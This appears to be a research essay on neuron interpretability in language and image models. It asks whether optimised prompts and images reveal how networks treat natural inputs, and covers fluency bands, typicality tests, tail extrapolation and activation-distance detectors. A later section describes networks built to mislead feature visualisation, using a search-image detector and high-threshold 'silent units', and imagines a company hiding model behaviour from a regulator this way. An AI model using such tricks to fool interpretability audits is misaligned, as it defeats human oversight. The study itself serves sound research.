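The band from 3 to 9 nats corresponds to perplexities from 20 to about 8,100. Graham and colleagues chose it to match the range they observed in human text, and set the lower limit to exclude repetition. The upper limit is high enough that both prompts that drove the "example" neuron's activation above 10 in the Pythia experiments would pass, including "Thedate\*KKril%). example,".

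For 12-token slices of the Pile, 9 nats is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean and 3 nats is 0.6 below it. If the cross-entropies were normally distributed, about a quarter of the slices would fall below the band and almost none above it. The prompts in ContextBench are three times as long, which lowers the cross-entropy of natural text further. The comparison is inexact because the models and corpora differ, but the benchmark's counts are consistent with it. The band is meant to test naturalness, yet it excluded more of the natural text (21% of the corpus examples and 57% of GPT-4o's texts) than of the optimised text (10% of EPO's prompts).

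This odd result had little effect on the averages, and widening the cross-entropy band would not change them much. Including every text, whatever its cross-entropy, raises EPO's average from 3.1 to 3.3 times the corpus maximum and lowers the corpus examples' average from 0.85 to 0.80.

Narrowing it could matter more. Graham and colleagues do not report results for an upper limit of 6, but Thompson and colleagues published every prompt on the Pareto frontier for six Pythia neurons, with one run for each neuron. We can use those prompts to work out how much higher activation gets when the limit on cross-entropy is 3 nats higher.

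| Neuron | Highest activation below 6 nats | Highest activation below 9 nats | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 3.93 | 5.89 | 50% |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 2.54 | 3.41 | 34% |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 5.11 | 6.75 | 32% |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.18 | 3.62 | 14% |
| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 4.84 | 5.41 | 12% |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 3.30 | 4.59 | 39% |

As the limit on cross-entropy rises, the text changes more than the activation does. For the layer 17 neuron, the highest-activating prompt below 6 nats contains "is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", which reads like an advertisement. The highest-activating prompt below 9 nats contains "The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA", and its activation is 14% higher.

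If latents in Gemma behave like these neurons, a limit of 6 would reduce EPO's activations by at most a third. The average of 3.1 times the corpus maximum would still be above 2, but a few latents with ratios as high as 27 raise that average. Among the latents that respond to few different words, the best method averaged between 1.6 and 2.1 times the corpus maximum in seven of the nine groups. Cutting those averages by a third leaves between 1.1 and 1.4, and a group with an average that close to 1 would probably include several latents that natural text activates more strongly than optimised text does. The 95% figure would then fall, though six neurons are too few to estimate how far.

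Graham and colleagues checked cross-entropy against human judgement. Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from a different task in the benchmark, in which a sentence in a story is rewritten. The ratings followed cross-entropy closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This supports using cross-entropy to order texts by fluency, but it doesn't help to choose between 6 and 9 as the limit, because the correlation doesn't depend on where the limit is set.

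The searches do less well in a test with no band. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations on 486 Gemma latents, ranking each optimised prompt against the top 15 dataset examples and counting a place in the top five as a success. ADAPT succeeded on a substantial share of latents where GCG failed, so GCG often did not match the fifth-best natural example, even though its prompts could be gibberish. EPO usually did worse than GCG.

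Dropping the fluency limit can only make high activations easier to reach, so the band can't account for the difference from ContextBench. The choice of latents and the search effort are more likely causes. Cardoso and colleagues sampled latents from six layers across the model, while Graham and colleagues hand-picked interesting ones from layer 15 upwards. In the newer test, EPO also had prompts of 8 to 15 tokens and one run of 50 rounds, compared with 36 tokens and three runs of 150 rounds in ContextBench. The 95% therefore depends on the latents and the search budget as well as the band.

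Cardoso and colleagues also give a reason not to dismiss prompts just because they lie above the natural region. Three raters scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). GCG's prompts scored higher the more strongly they activated the latent, with a correlation of 0.65, and those that beat the top dataset example were overwhelmingly interpretable. But the raters could see an explanation of the latent and its top dataset examples, which makes a familiar pattern much easier to spot in gibberish.

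## Why ordinary loss and activation values do not settle the matter

The map describes a text by two numbers, its cross-entropy and one neuron's activation. Some very odd texts have a low cross-entropy, so a text that looks fluent on the map may still be one that nobody would write. The upper edge of the natural region depends on how much text the researcher scanned. Even when one neuron's activation is ordinary, the thousands of others may together be in a state that natural text never produces.

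### Text that is too easy to predict

Repetition makes text easy to predict without making it ordinary. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, to score 2,786 passages from well-written Wikipedia articles. The average perplexity was 412, though a few extreme passages inflated it. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times, the average fell to 4.8, and no passage's perplexity rose.

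When the same ten tokens have appeared nine times in a row, a tenth copy is a sensible prediction. The start of the repetition is unusual, but it produces a high loss on only a few tokens, and the average spreads that loss over more than a hundred predictable ones.

An upper limit alone, like the 6 nats that Thompson and colleagues used, lets all such text through, so ContextBench also has a lower limit.

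*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) uses an example that amounts to tossing a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet it comes up only about three times in ten trillion attempts. Its average surprise is 0.29 nats per toss, while a sequence with 75 heads averages 0.56. Each sequence with roughly 75 heads is less probable than 100 heads, but there are so many of them that together they account for nearly all outcomes.

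The same thing happens with continuous numbers. Take a standard Gaussian distribution in 5,120 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in Pythia-12B. Every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the most probable point is the origin. A sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 5,120 squares that average 1 each, so its distance is about √5,120, or 71.6 standard deviations. This distance varies by only about 0.7 from sample to sample, so nearly all samples lie between 69 and 74. The density is about e²⁵⁶⁰ times higher at the origin than at a typical sample, but there is almost no volume near the origin, because halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2⁵¹²⁰.

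The thin shell at 71.6 is this distribution's *typical set*, the region that holds nearly all of its samples. Real activations do not follow a standard Gaussian, but in any distribution with this many dimensions, the most probable point can be one that never appears among its samples.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, wanted to explain a strange result with image generators. Glow, a generator that assigns a probability density to every image, had learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It nevertheless gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which it never generated itself. They proposed a test that rejects inputs with too little surprise as well as inputs with too much:

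1. Average the model's surprise over the training data.
2. Draw many batches of M examples from natural data that the model did not train on, and record how far each batch's average surprise is from the training average.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99% of these batches stay within.
4. Reject a new batch if its average surprise is further away than this, in either direction.

With Glow, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, while rejecting 1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 batches. It failed with PixelCNN, another generator, trained on pictures of clothing. PixelCNN's losses on pictures of letters happened to have almost the same distribution as its losses on clothing, so the test rejected only 1% of letter batches, even with 25 pictures in each.

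The same test applies directly to text. If the cross-entropies of 12-token slices of the Pile are normally distributed with the mean of 3.7 and standard deviation of 1.1 given earlier, a single prompt passes if its average cross-entropy is between 0.9 and 6.5 nats per token. This is a weak test, because a very repetitive prompt can pass it. Suppose a prompt repeats a three-token phrase four times, and the total surprise of each copy is 15, 6, 2 and 2 nats in turn. The average is 2.1 nats per token, well inside the range.

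Testing ten prompts together narrows the range for their average to between 2.8 and 4.6. But the result then applies only to the group, and a researcher usually wants to know about a single prompt. Gibberish and repetition in the same batch can also cancel out in the average.

### Objections to typicality

In the repeated phrase, the surprise drops from 5 nats per token in the first copy to less than 1 in the third, and the average hides this drop. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes a test for this kind of structure. The test predicts each value in an image from the values before it and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, which they should not be in natural data. One constructed example is a sequence that repeats the same two numbers for ever, chosen so that the average square is exactly 1. A typicality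 test that uses only the distance from the origin can't reject this sequence, but the correlation test detects the repetition.

Their results on single images are mixed. They report the chance that a test ranks a random odd image as odder than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and house numbers as the odd data, a test that rejects only low-density images scored 0.16, worse than guessing. The two-sided test scored 0.69 and the correlation test 0.83. When the odd images were celebrity faces instead, the two-sided test scored 0.77, lower than the 0.88 from rejecting only low-density images. With a broader photograph collection as the ordinary data and house numbers as the odd data, the two-sided test scored 0.93 and the correlation test 0.62.

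Zhang and colleagues proved that for essentially any test that reduces a single input to one number, some other source of inputs exists on which the test does no better than guessing. For cross-entropy, such a source could have one odd text for each level of cross-entropy and supply that text exactly as often as natural text reaches that level. Its cross-entropies would have the same distribution as those of natural text, so no rule based on cross-entropy could separate the two. How good a test is therefore depends on the kinds of odd input one expects.

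They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. In the coin example, one could replace one ordinary sequence in the typical set with the sequence of 100 heads. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, so the typical set is not the only small set that contains nearly all the probability.

Zhang and colleagues think the image generators assigned the wrong probabilities to images of house numbers, and they show how small the error could be. Suppose there are a million natural images, all equally probable, and 10,000 unnatural ones. A model gives 99% of its probability to the natural images and spreads the other 1% evenly over the unnatural ones. Each unnatural image is then slightly more probable than each natural one, although the model generates unnatural images only 1% of the time. Its average loss on natural images is only 0.01 nats higher than a perfect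 model's, so the error would be hard to detect from the loss.

This matters more for optimised text than for the images in these experiments. Nobody chose the house-number images to exploit the generator's mistakes, but EPO tries tens of thousands of prompts and keeps those with a low cross-entropy. If the scoring model assigns too low a cross-entropy to some unusual strings, the search will tend to find them.

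### Text length and the scoring model

Scoring the finished prompts with a second model that took no part in the search partly solves this problem. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both to guide the search and to measure fluency, so their cross-entropies are probably a little too low. A second model has its own errors, but the search did not select prompts to fit them. If the two models split text into different tokens, each model's total surprise should be divided by the number of characters before the scores are compared.

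*Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) extends this idea. Because a trained model's typical set differs from that of the true distribution, it proposes training several models and accepting only inputs that lie in the typical sets of all of them. This works to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Language models trained on much the same web text may share many mistakes, and all of them will assign high probability to the tenth copy of a sentence.

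Perplexity needs a separate adjustment for passage length. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and that the values became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. Even removing the final punctuation mark from each passage raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

Prompts of different lengths become comparable if each cross-entropy is measured against natural text of the same length:

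z = (cross-entropy − natural mean at that length) / natural standard deviation at that length.

Thompson and colleagues plotted the mean and spread for the Pile at a range of lengths, as this calculation requires. The slices must also begin the way the prompts do. A slice cut from the middle of a sentence starts without context, as a random optimised prompt does, but a complete sentence gives the model an easier start.

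### How much the natural maximum would rise

The "example" neuron's optimised prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above the natural ones at a cross-entropy of 4. The training run covered 600 times as many tokens as the scan. Whether the training text would produce activations as high as the optimised prompts did depends on how quickly activations become rarer as they increase.

Suppose that above a certain level, every increase of s in activation reduces the number of passages that reach it by a factor of e, about 2.7. This is an exponential tail with scale s. In n passages, the fraction above an activation a is C·exp(−a/s) for some constant C, so the level that about one passage exceeds is a = s ln(nC). Scanning k times as many passages changes n to kn, which raises that level, and the expected maximum with it, by

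s ln k.

For k = 600, the rise is 6.4s, so a scale s of about 0.16 would close a gap of 1, 0.2 a gap of 1.3, and 0.23 a gap of 1.5.

These figures are illustrative because Thompson and colleagues do not report s. They depend on the tail being exponential all the way up, the passages being independent, and the scanned text being a fair sample of the training text. The optimised value is also treated as fixed, although more runs of EPO might raise it.

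The top dataset examples are enough for a rough estimate of s. In an exponential tail, the average excess over any level is s, so with 64 examples, the estimate is the average amount by which the other 63 activations exceed the lowest. If the lowest is 7.0 and the others average 7.2, then s is 0.2, with a standard error of about 13%. The range gives a quicker check, because the highest of 64 examples should exceed the lowest by about 4.7s on average, or 0.95 if s is 0.2. If the top 64 span roughly one unit of activation, the full training text could plausibly match the optimised prompts, but if they span only 0.3, it probably could not.

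Copies of the same passage should count once, because the web is full of duplicates, which make the tail look shorter or longer than it is. The examples should also come from the part of the map at a cross-entropy of 4, where the gap was measured, rather than from the overall top 64.

To fit this kind of tail, Jones and colleagues plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score against the score, and extend a straight line through the ten highest points. An exponential tail is a straight line with a slope of −1/s on this plot. They justify the fit with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with sample maxima. The maxima of many different distributions approach one of three standard forms, including the Gumbel distribution, which has an exponential upper tail.

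Their experiments give some reason to fit only the top of the sample. When they forecast the highest probability that any query would elicit a harmful answer, a curve fitted to the whole sample gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The line through the top ten gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. Their forecasts covered deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the sample, so a factor of 600 is within the range they tried.

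However, their score was −ln(−ln p), which stretches out the scale near p = 1, rather than the raw probability p. A neuron's raw activation may not be the right quantity to extrapolate. If the logarithm of the activation has the exponential tail, scanning more text multiplies the maximum by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. Plotting both versions should show which gives a straighter line, though the two can be hard to tell apart with ten or even 64 points.

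Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests to forecast the highest harm probability in a new set of queries. If F(τ) is the fraction of evaluated queries with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The forecasts matched the new set well, but this was an easy case because the new set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and a random split puts rewordings of most requests in both sets.

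Their use of *importance sampling* to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each query is more useful for neurons. They steer a copy of the model so that harmful answers become common, sample from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. The average weight across all samples, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

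The same calculation could estimate how often a neuron's activation exceeds 8. A steered model would write text that tends to activate the neuron, the unsteered model would process that text, and each sample would be weighted to correct for the steering. This would estimate the rate in text that the language model writes, not in the Pile, and a small sample would miss any kind of trigger that the steered model rarely produces. But it would give an estimate where a scan might find no examples.

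Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewordings could change a query's harm probability by several orders of magnitude. If neurons are similarly sensitive, a scan can include many passages on the right subject and still miss the wording that matters. For a particular optimised prompt, one can search the training text for its key phrase and run only the passages that contain it, which takes less computation than a larger scan.

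### Ordinary neurons in an unusual state

Even a prompt well inside the natural region may put the network as a whole into a state that natural text does not produce, as in the hypothetical model whose weekday and DNA neurons were both active. Checking each neuron separately would not detect this, and would also wrongly reject much natural text. If each of 5,120 coordinates has a one in a thousand chance of being outside its usual range, a natural state has about five such coordinates on average.

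The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how coordinates vary together. For a state x, it is the square root of

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the natural states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The state (2, 2) is at a distance of 2.1, and the state (2, −2) is at a distance of 8.9. Both contain only values within two standard deviations of the mean, but the neurons almost never move in opposite directions.

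In high dimensions, a low value of this distance can mislead, as it can with cross-entropy. Natural states in 5,120 dimensions would typically be about 71.6 from the mean, so a state at a distance of 20 is highly unusual even though it is closer. The distance therefore has to be checked against both ends of the natural range.

An activation vector can be unusual even when its distance from the centre of the distribution is typical. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a standard Gaussian in five dimensions and the point (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is at exactly the typical distance from the origin. That point is only mildly unusual. In 5,120 dimensions, the equivalent point has one coordinate at 71.6 standard deviations and all the others at zero, yet its distance is still typical. A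 search that pushes one activation as high as possible could produce a milder version of this.

A mean and a covariance matrix also treat natural states as a single cluster. If the states form two separate clusters, perhaps English text and computer code, the mean may lie in the empty space between them. The covariance matrix has 13 million separate entries, so estimates are unreliable in directions where natural states hardly vary. Dividing by the tiny variance in such a direction turns a negligible departure into a large distance.

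*Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from a new state to the closest, or tenth closest, of many stored natural states. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution and handles clusters well, but it can fail badly in high dimensions. Two independent samples from the 5,120-dimensional Gaussian are about 101 apart, while the origin is only 71.6 from each of them, so by this measure the origin is closer to the data than a new sample is. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, so the effect should be weaker, but it doesn't disappear.

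Another measure is a sparse autoencoder's *reconstruction error*, the part of a state it fails to reproduce. A large error suggests that the state contains something that was rare or absent in the autoencoder's training data. A small error is weaker evidence that the state is ordinary, because the autoencoder can also reproduce some unusual states. If it has one latent for weekdays and another for DNA, it can reproduce a state with both active by adding the two directions, even though no natural text activates them together. It can also reproduce a latent at ten times its usual activation, because the output is a longer vector in the same direction.

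In Osada and colleagues' tests with large photographs, reconstruction error ranked odd images above ordinary ones more than 95% of the time on average. But they measured an image generator's error in reproducing the image itself, not an autoencoder's error in reproducing a network's activations.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) contains the most thorough criticism of distance tests. Li, Lu and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class in the last layer before the output of image classifiers. One small network had learned to recognise only airplanes, cats and trucks. When it was shown dogs, the distance ranked them as odder than natural inputs 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The network had no reason to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly.

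For Li and colleagues this is a failure because they want to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it may be the right answer for someone studying a neuron. The dog is an unfamiliar input that puts the network into a familiar state, as a garbled sentence about Tuesday can, so the neuron probably does next what it does for cats.

Their other, more damaging finding is that most directions in the activations were irrelevant to telling odd images from ordinary ones and added noise to the distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the ranking score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the odd images, and directions that worked for one kind, such as textures, made the test worse for another. Detection also improved steadily as they deliberately made their density model fit natural activations less well by replacing the measured covariances with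 generic ones.

The evidence on language concerns the model's confidence in its output, not its activations. BART, a language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of examples from its own dataset also accepted more than 92% of examples from each of two other datasets. One of these sets the same task, so high confidence there is hardly a mistake, but the other sets a different task, pairing questions with sentences that may answer them.

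The objection that nobody can know the odd inputs in advance is weaker here, because running EPO produces them. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on activations from both ordinary and odd images to find the best result any distance test could achieve. A researcher could do the same with natural and optimised texts matched for length, cross-entropy and the neuron's activation. All the prompts from one EPO run should go into either the training set or the test set, because they descend from one another and the classifier could otherwise succeed by recognising test prompts that resemble their relatives in the training set.

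If such a classifier had enough examples to learn from and still could not separate the two groups on new runs, that would be better evidence of a natural state than a short distance to some average. If it could separate them, the direction it used might still have no effect on later layers, as with a trace of a rare token at the start of the prompt. Removing that direction from the activations and checking whether the neuron's value or the model's output changes would help show whether the direction matters.

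## Whether networks process optimised inputs as they process natural ones

Geirhos and colleagues made the most direct comparison of internal states, using an image classifier called Inception-V1. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They studied its last-layer neurons, whose purpose is undisputed because each corresponds to one class. If an optimised image for the airliner neuron shows how the network recognises airliners, it should activate much the same neurons in the earlier layers as photographs of airliners do.

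### The layer test

The test uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if two images rank a layer's activations in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In each layer, Geirhos and colleagues computed it for three kinds of pair:

- two photographs from the same class
- two photographs from different classes
- a photograph and an optimised image for the same class, made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues

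They then rescaled the third result so that 0 means "as different as photographs of unrelated things" and 1 means "as similar as photographs of the same thing":

score = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different).

Suppose that in some layer the activations for two airliner photographs correlate at 0.40 on average, those for an airliner and a pizza at 0.30, and those for an airliner photograph and the optimised airliner at 0.31. The score is (0.31 − 0.30) / (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.1. A score near zero means that the optimised airliner correlates with airliner photographs barely more than a pizza photograph does, though the activations may still be correlated.

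Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computation. The researchers drew ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, left out photographs the network misclassified, and compared a fraction of the remaining pairs.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that an optimised image was no more similar to photographs of its own class than photographs of other classes were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

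Some rise at the end is unavoidable because the search has forced the last-layer neuron to a high activation. The layers just below feed that neuron directly, so they have to produce something like the pattern it responds to. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in late layers can still come from different paths through the earlier ones.

To check whether any unfamiliar image would score as badly, they replaced the photographs in the two baselines with photographs from other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, photographs of the same kind of object were still far more similar to each other than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. A moderate shift away from the training data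 therefore can't explain the low scores. A larger shift might, because a photograph of an unfamiliar object still has ordinary edges, lighting and composition, and an optimised image may have none of these.

### What passing or failing the test shows

Geirhos and colleagues treat passing the test as necessary for trusting an optimised image, but they give a case where an image that passes would mislead. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a neuron responds only to the grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would pass, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the neuron detects cows. Top dataset examples would mislead the reader in the same way, and they pass automatically because they are natural images.

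They conclude from the failure that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This seems right about the intermediate steps of processing. Knowing which mid-level neurons an optimised airliner image activates does not justify assuming that real airliners activate the same ones.

The failure is weaker evidence of what the last-layer neuron responds to, partly because the correlation counts every activation in a layer equally, whether or not the neuron depends on it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), a method that matches the activations of real images instead of maximising a single activation, gives an example. Two neurons are strongly active on the same photograph, one on an animal's ears and the other on the background, but only the first is relevant to a later neuron that detects ears. If an optimised image reproduced the ears but not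 the background, its activations would correlate less with the photograph's, even though the ear detector would have received everything it uses.

Layout may also lower the score. The first convolutional layer of Inception-V1 outputs 802,816 values, one for each of 64 filters at each of 112 × 112 positions. Two images therefore correlate well only if they have similar patterns in similar places. Photographs of one class often share a composition, with the object near the middle, while optimised images tend to repeat a pattern across the whole frame. Averaging each filter's values over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

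The test also covers only class neurons in one network, and only one way of making optimised images. A neuron in a middle layer has no agreed class of photographs to compare its optimised images with. One could use its top dataset examples instead, but the result would depend on whether those examples represent what the neuron does.

### Networks built to mislead the search

The idea for the layer test came from a network that Geirhos and colleagues had altered. They wanted to know whether a neuron's optimised image could change to something unrelated while its behaviour on photographs stayed the same.

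Their first construction wires six units together. Unit F is the network's existing feather neuron, and unit D is its existing doughnut neuron. Unit E is a detector that puts out 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by a search. The other three units compute

B = max(0, D − kE),

C = max(0, F + kE − k),

A = B + C,

where k is a constant larger than any activation of D or F. Unit A takes the place of the feather neuron. The table works through three cases with k = 100 and invented activations.

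| Input | D (doughnut) | F (feather) | E | B | C | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image partway through a search | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

On photographs, A equals F. During a search, A equals D, and C stays at zero under small changes to the image. The gradient therefore comes only from the doughnut neuron, so the search produces an image of a doughnut even though the unit responds to feathers in photographs.

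The detector has to work from the first step of the search, when the image is still random noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images taken from different stages of searches, and it classified 99.49% of new images correctly. When they gave every neuron in the last layer such a circuit, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%, because the detector sometimes misclassifies a photograph as a search image. They could then shuffle the optimised images of the whole layer, or make a neuron's optimised image show the Mona Lisa by writing the painting into a filter.

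Their second construction needs no detector because it exploits the gap between the activations of optimised and natural images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found that optimised images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as those of the most activating photographs.

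Geirhos and colleagues added a *silent unit* to each of 512 units in one layer of another classifier, ResNet-50. The silent unit's filter combines the original unit's filter with an unrelated pattern, and its threshold is so high that no natural image they tested activates it. On photographs it adds zero to the original output, so the network's accuracy did not change. A search for an optimised image soon passes the threshold, after which the added pattern dominates. The optimised images for all 512 units were nearly identical, even when the search started from a photograph instead of noise.

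The trick reduced accuracy slightly more in a network trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input. In that network, the two ranges of activation were closer together, and for some units a photograph produced a higher activation than the optimised image. The researchers had to lower the threshold to the 99th percentile of natural activations, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

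An altered neuron of this kind can behave exactly like the original up to an activation of 8, the highest that photographs produce, and respond to anything above that. Its activation of 10 on an optimised image is real, but the explanation a reader would draw from the image is wrong for every photograph. This shows only that such networks can exist. Ordinary training puts no pressure on a network to develop a detector for search images, and little on what a neuron does above the range that the training data reach. Something like a silent unit might therefore arise by accident, though these experiments don't show that it does.

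Someone might want to mislead the search. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a company that hides part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on feature visualisation. They concede that an auditor who knew of a particular trick could easily check for it, but there are many possible tricks. The circuit would probably be harder to build for a language model, because its detector would have to distinguish EPO's most fluent prompts from ordinary text.

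### Changing the top examples and leaving the optimised image alone

Top dataset examples can also mislead. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, a little further. A *channel* in this network is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions. They aimed to push each channel's activations to zero on the ten photographs that had most activated it, while keeping the network's final outputs the same.

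They did this for all the channels of the fifth convolutional layer at once. In the channels they show, other photographs, usually from different classes, replaced almost all of the original top five, while the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In a second version, they made photographs of goldfish appear among the top examples of many channels.

The optimised images hardly changed. One still suggested that its channel responded to cats, although most of the channel's top examples were now goldfish. Someone who saw only the top examples would have explained the altered channel differently from someone who saw only the optimised image.

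Most of the channels' behaviour on other photographs also survived the goldfish attack. Nanfack and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which averaged 0.65 after the attack, meaning that about 83% of pairs of photographs kept their order. So in this case the optimised image may have been a better guide to the channel as a whole than the top examples were. But the attack was designed to change the top examples, not the optimised images, so it can't show that optimised images are harder to manipulate, and the silent units suggest that they aren't.

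### What the highest and lowest points determine

These experiments all used searches that could have missed the true maximum. Geirhos and colleagues also worked out what a person could infer from a perfect search, one that finds the inputs with the highest and lowest possible activations and reports both values.

Knowing only the range of a neuron's activation, the person can always guess the midpoint. If the range is 0 to 10, a constant guess of 5 is never off by more than 5. The main theorem is that for a general neural network, no method of reading the two extremes guarantees a smaller maximum error. For any such method and any network, there is another network with the same extremes on which the method is off by at least half the range for some input.

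To see why, suppose the activations of two neurons depend only on x, the amount of striped texture in an image, measured from 0 to 1. Neuron 1 stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 10. Neuron 2 rises steadily to 10 by x = 0.5, then stays there.

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

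Both neurons have an activation of 0 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 1, so a search may return the same two images for both. At x = 0.5, one neuron has an activation of 0 and the other has an activation of 10. If a person guesses the same number for both neurons there, the guess is off by at least 5 for one of them. The person also can't tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

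The example doesn't depend on neuron 2 reaching its maximum over a whole interval, which an alert researcher might notice. If neuron 2 instead rose to 9.9 at x = 0.5 and then slowly to 10 at x = 1, its maximum would be unique, but any single guess for the activation at x = 0.5 would still be off by at least 4.95 for one of the two neurons.

Both functions are made of straight pieces and never decrease, so assuming either property doesn't reduce the guaranteed error. Assuming that the function is convex, meaning that it curves only upwards, reduces the error from half the range to a quarter. The two extremes determine a straight line in one variable, but with two variables they may not determine even a perfectly linear neuron. Suppose the highest activation, 10, comes from an image with stripes and no wheels, and the lowest, 0, from one with wheels and no stripes. The neuron may respond only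 to stripes or only to the absence of wheels. On a striped image with wheels, its activation is 10 in the first case and 0 in the second.

A limit on how fast the activation can change makes the extremes more informative. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. In the stripes example, the activation rises by 10 over a distance of 1, so L is at least 10. If L is exactly 10, the activation must follow a straight line, so the extremes determine it at every x. If L is 12, the activation at x = 0.5 lies between 10 − 6 = 4 and 0 + 6 = 6, and the best guess is off by at most 1 at any x. If L is 20, both neurons in the table are possible again, so the worst-case error is back to 5.

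The bound is still useful close to the extremes. With L = 20, the activation at x = 0.95 must be at least 9. The activation on an optimised image therefore constrains the activation on images near it, and a smaller L extends this constraint to images further away. But small changes to the pixels can sharply change the output of an ordinary image network, so L is large, and photographs are usually far from optimised images. A researcher would also have to know L to use the bound.

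### How far a worst-case theorem applies

The theorem guarantees that a misleading network exists, but it gives no estimate of how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues reply to this objection that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar ones. How likely a trained network is to contain such functions remains an open problem, since an answer would require a much better theory of what training produces.

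They extend the result to top dataset examples, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ almost everywhere else. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt any explanation that rests on a few extreme inputs, whether natural or optimised, and does not favour natural examples over optimised ones.

If simpler functions are easier to understand from their extremes, simpler units in real networks should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1. They started searches from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how much the direction of the search turned from step to step. For a perfectly linear unit, it wouldn't turn at all. Units with less turning over the first couple of steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation weakened when they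 included all 512 steps, and another measure, how far the search's path strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to interpretability (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems fair because only one of the measures was related to interpretability.

### People predicting activations

Borowski and colleagues measured how well people can use optimised images to predict what a network does with photographs. Ten people familiar with image networks saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. The example images were either all optimised or all natural.

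The participants chose correctly 82% (±4 points) of the time with optimised examples and 92% (±2 points) with natural ones, where the margins are two standard errors. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with natural examples and about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied how many examples the participants saw.

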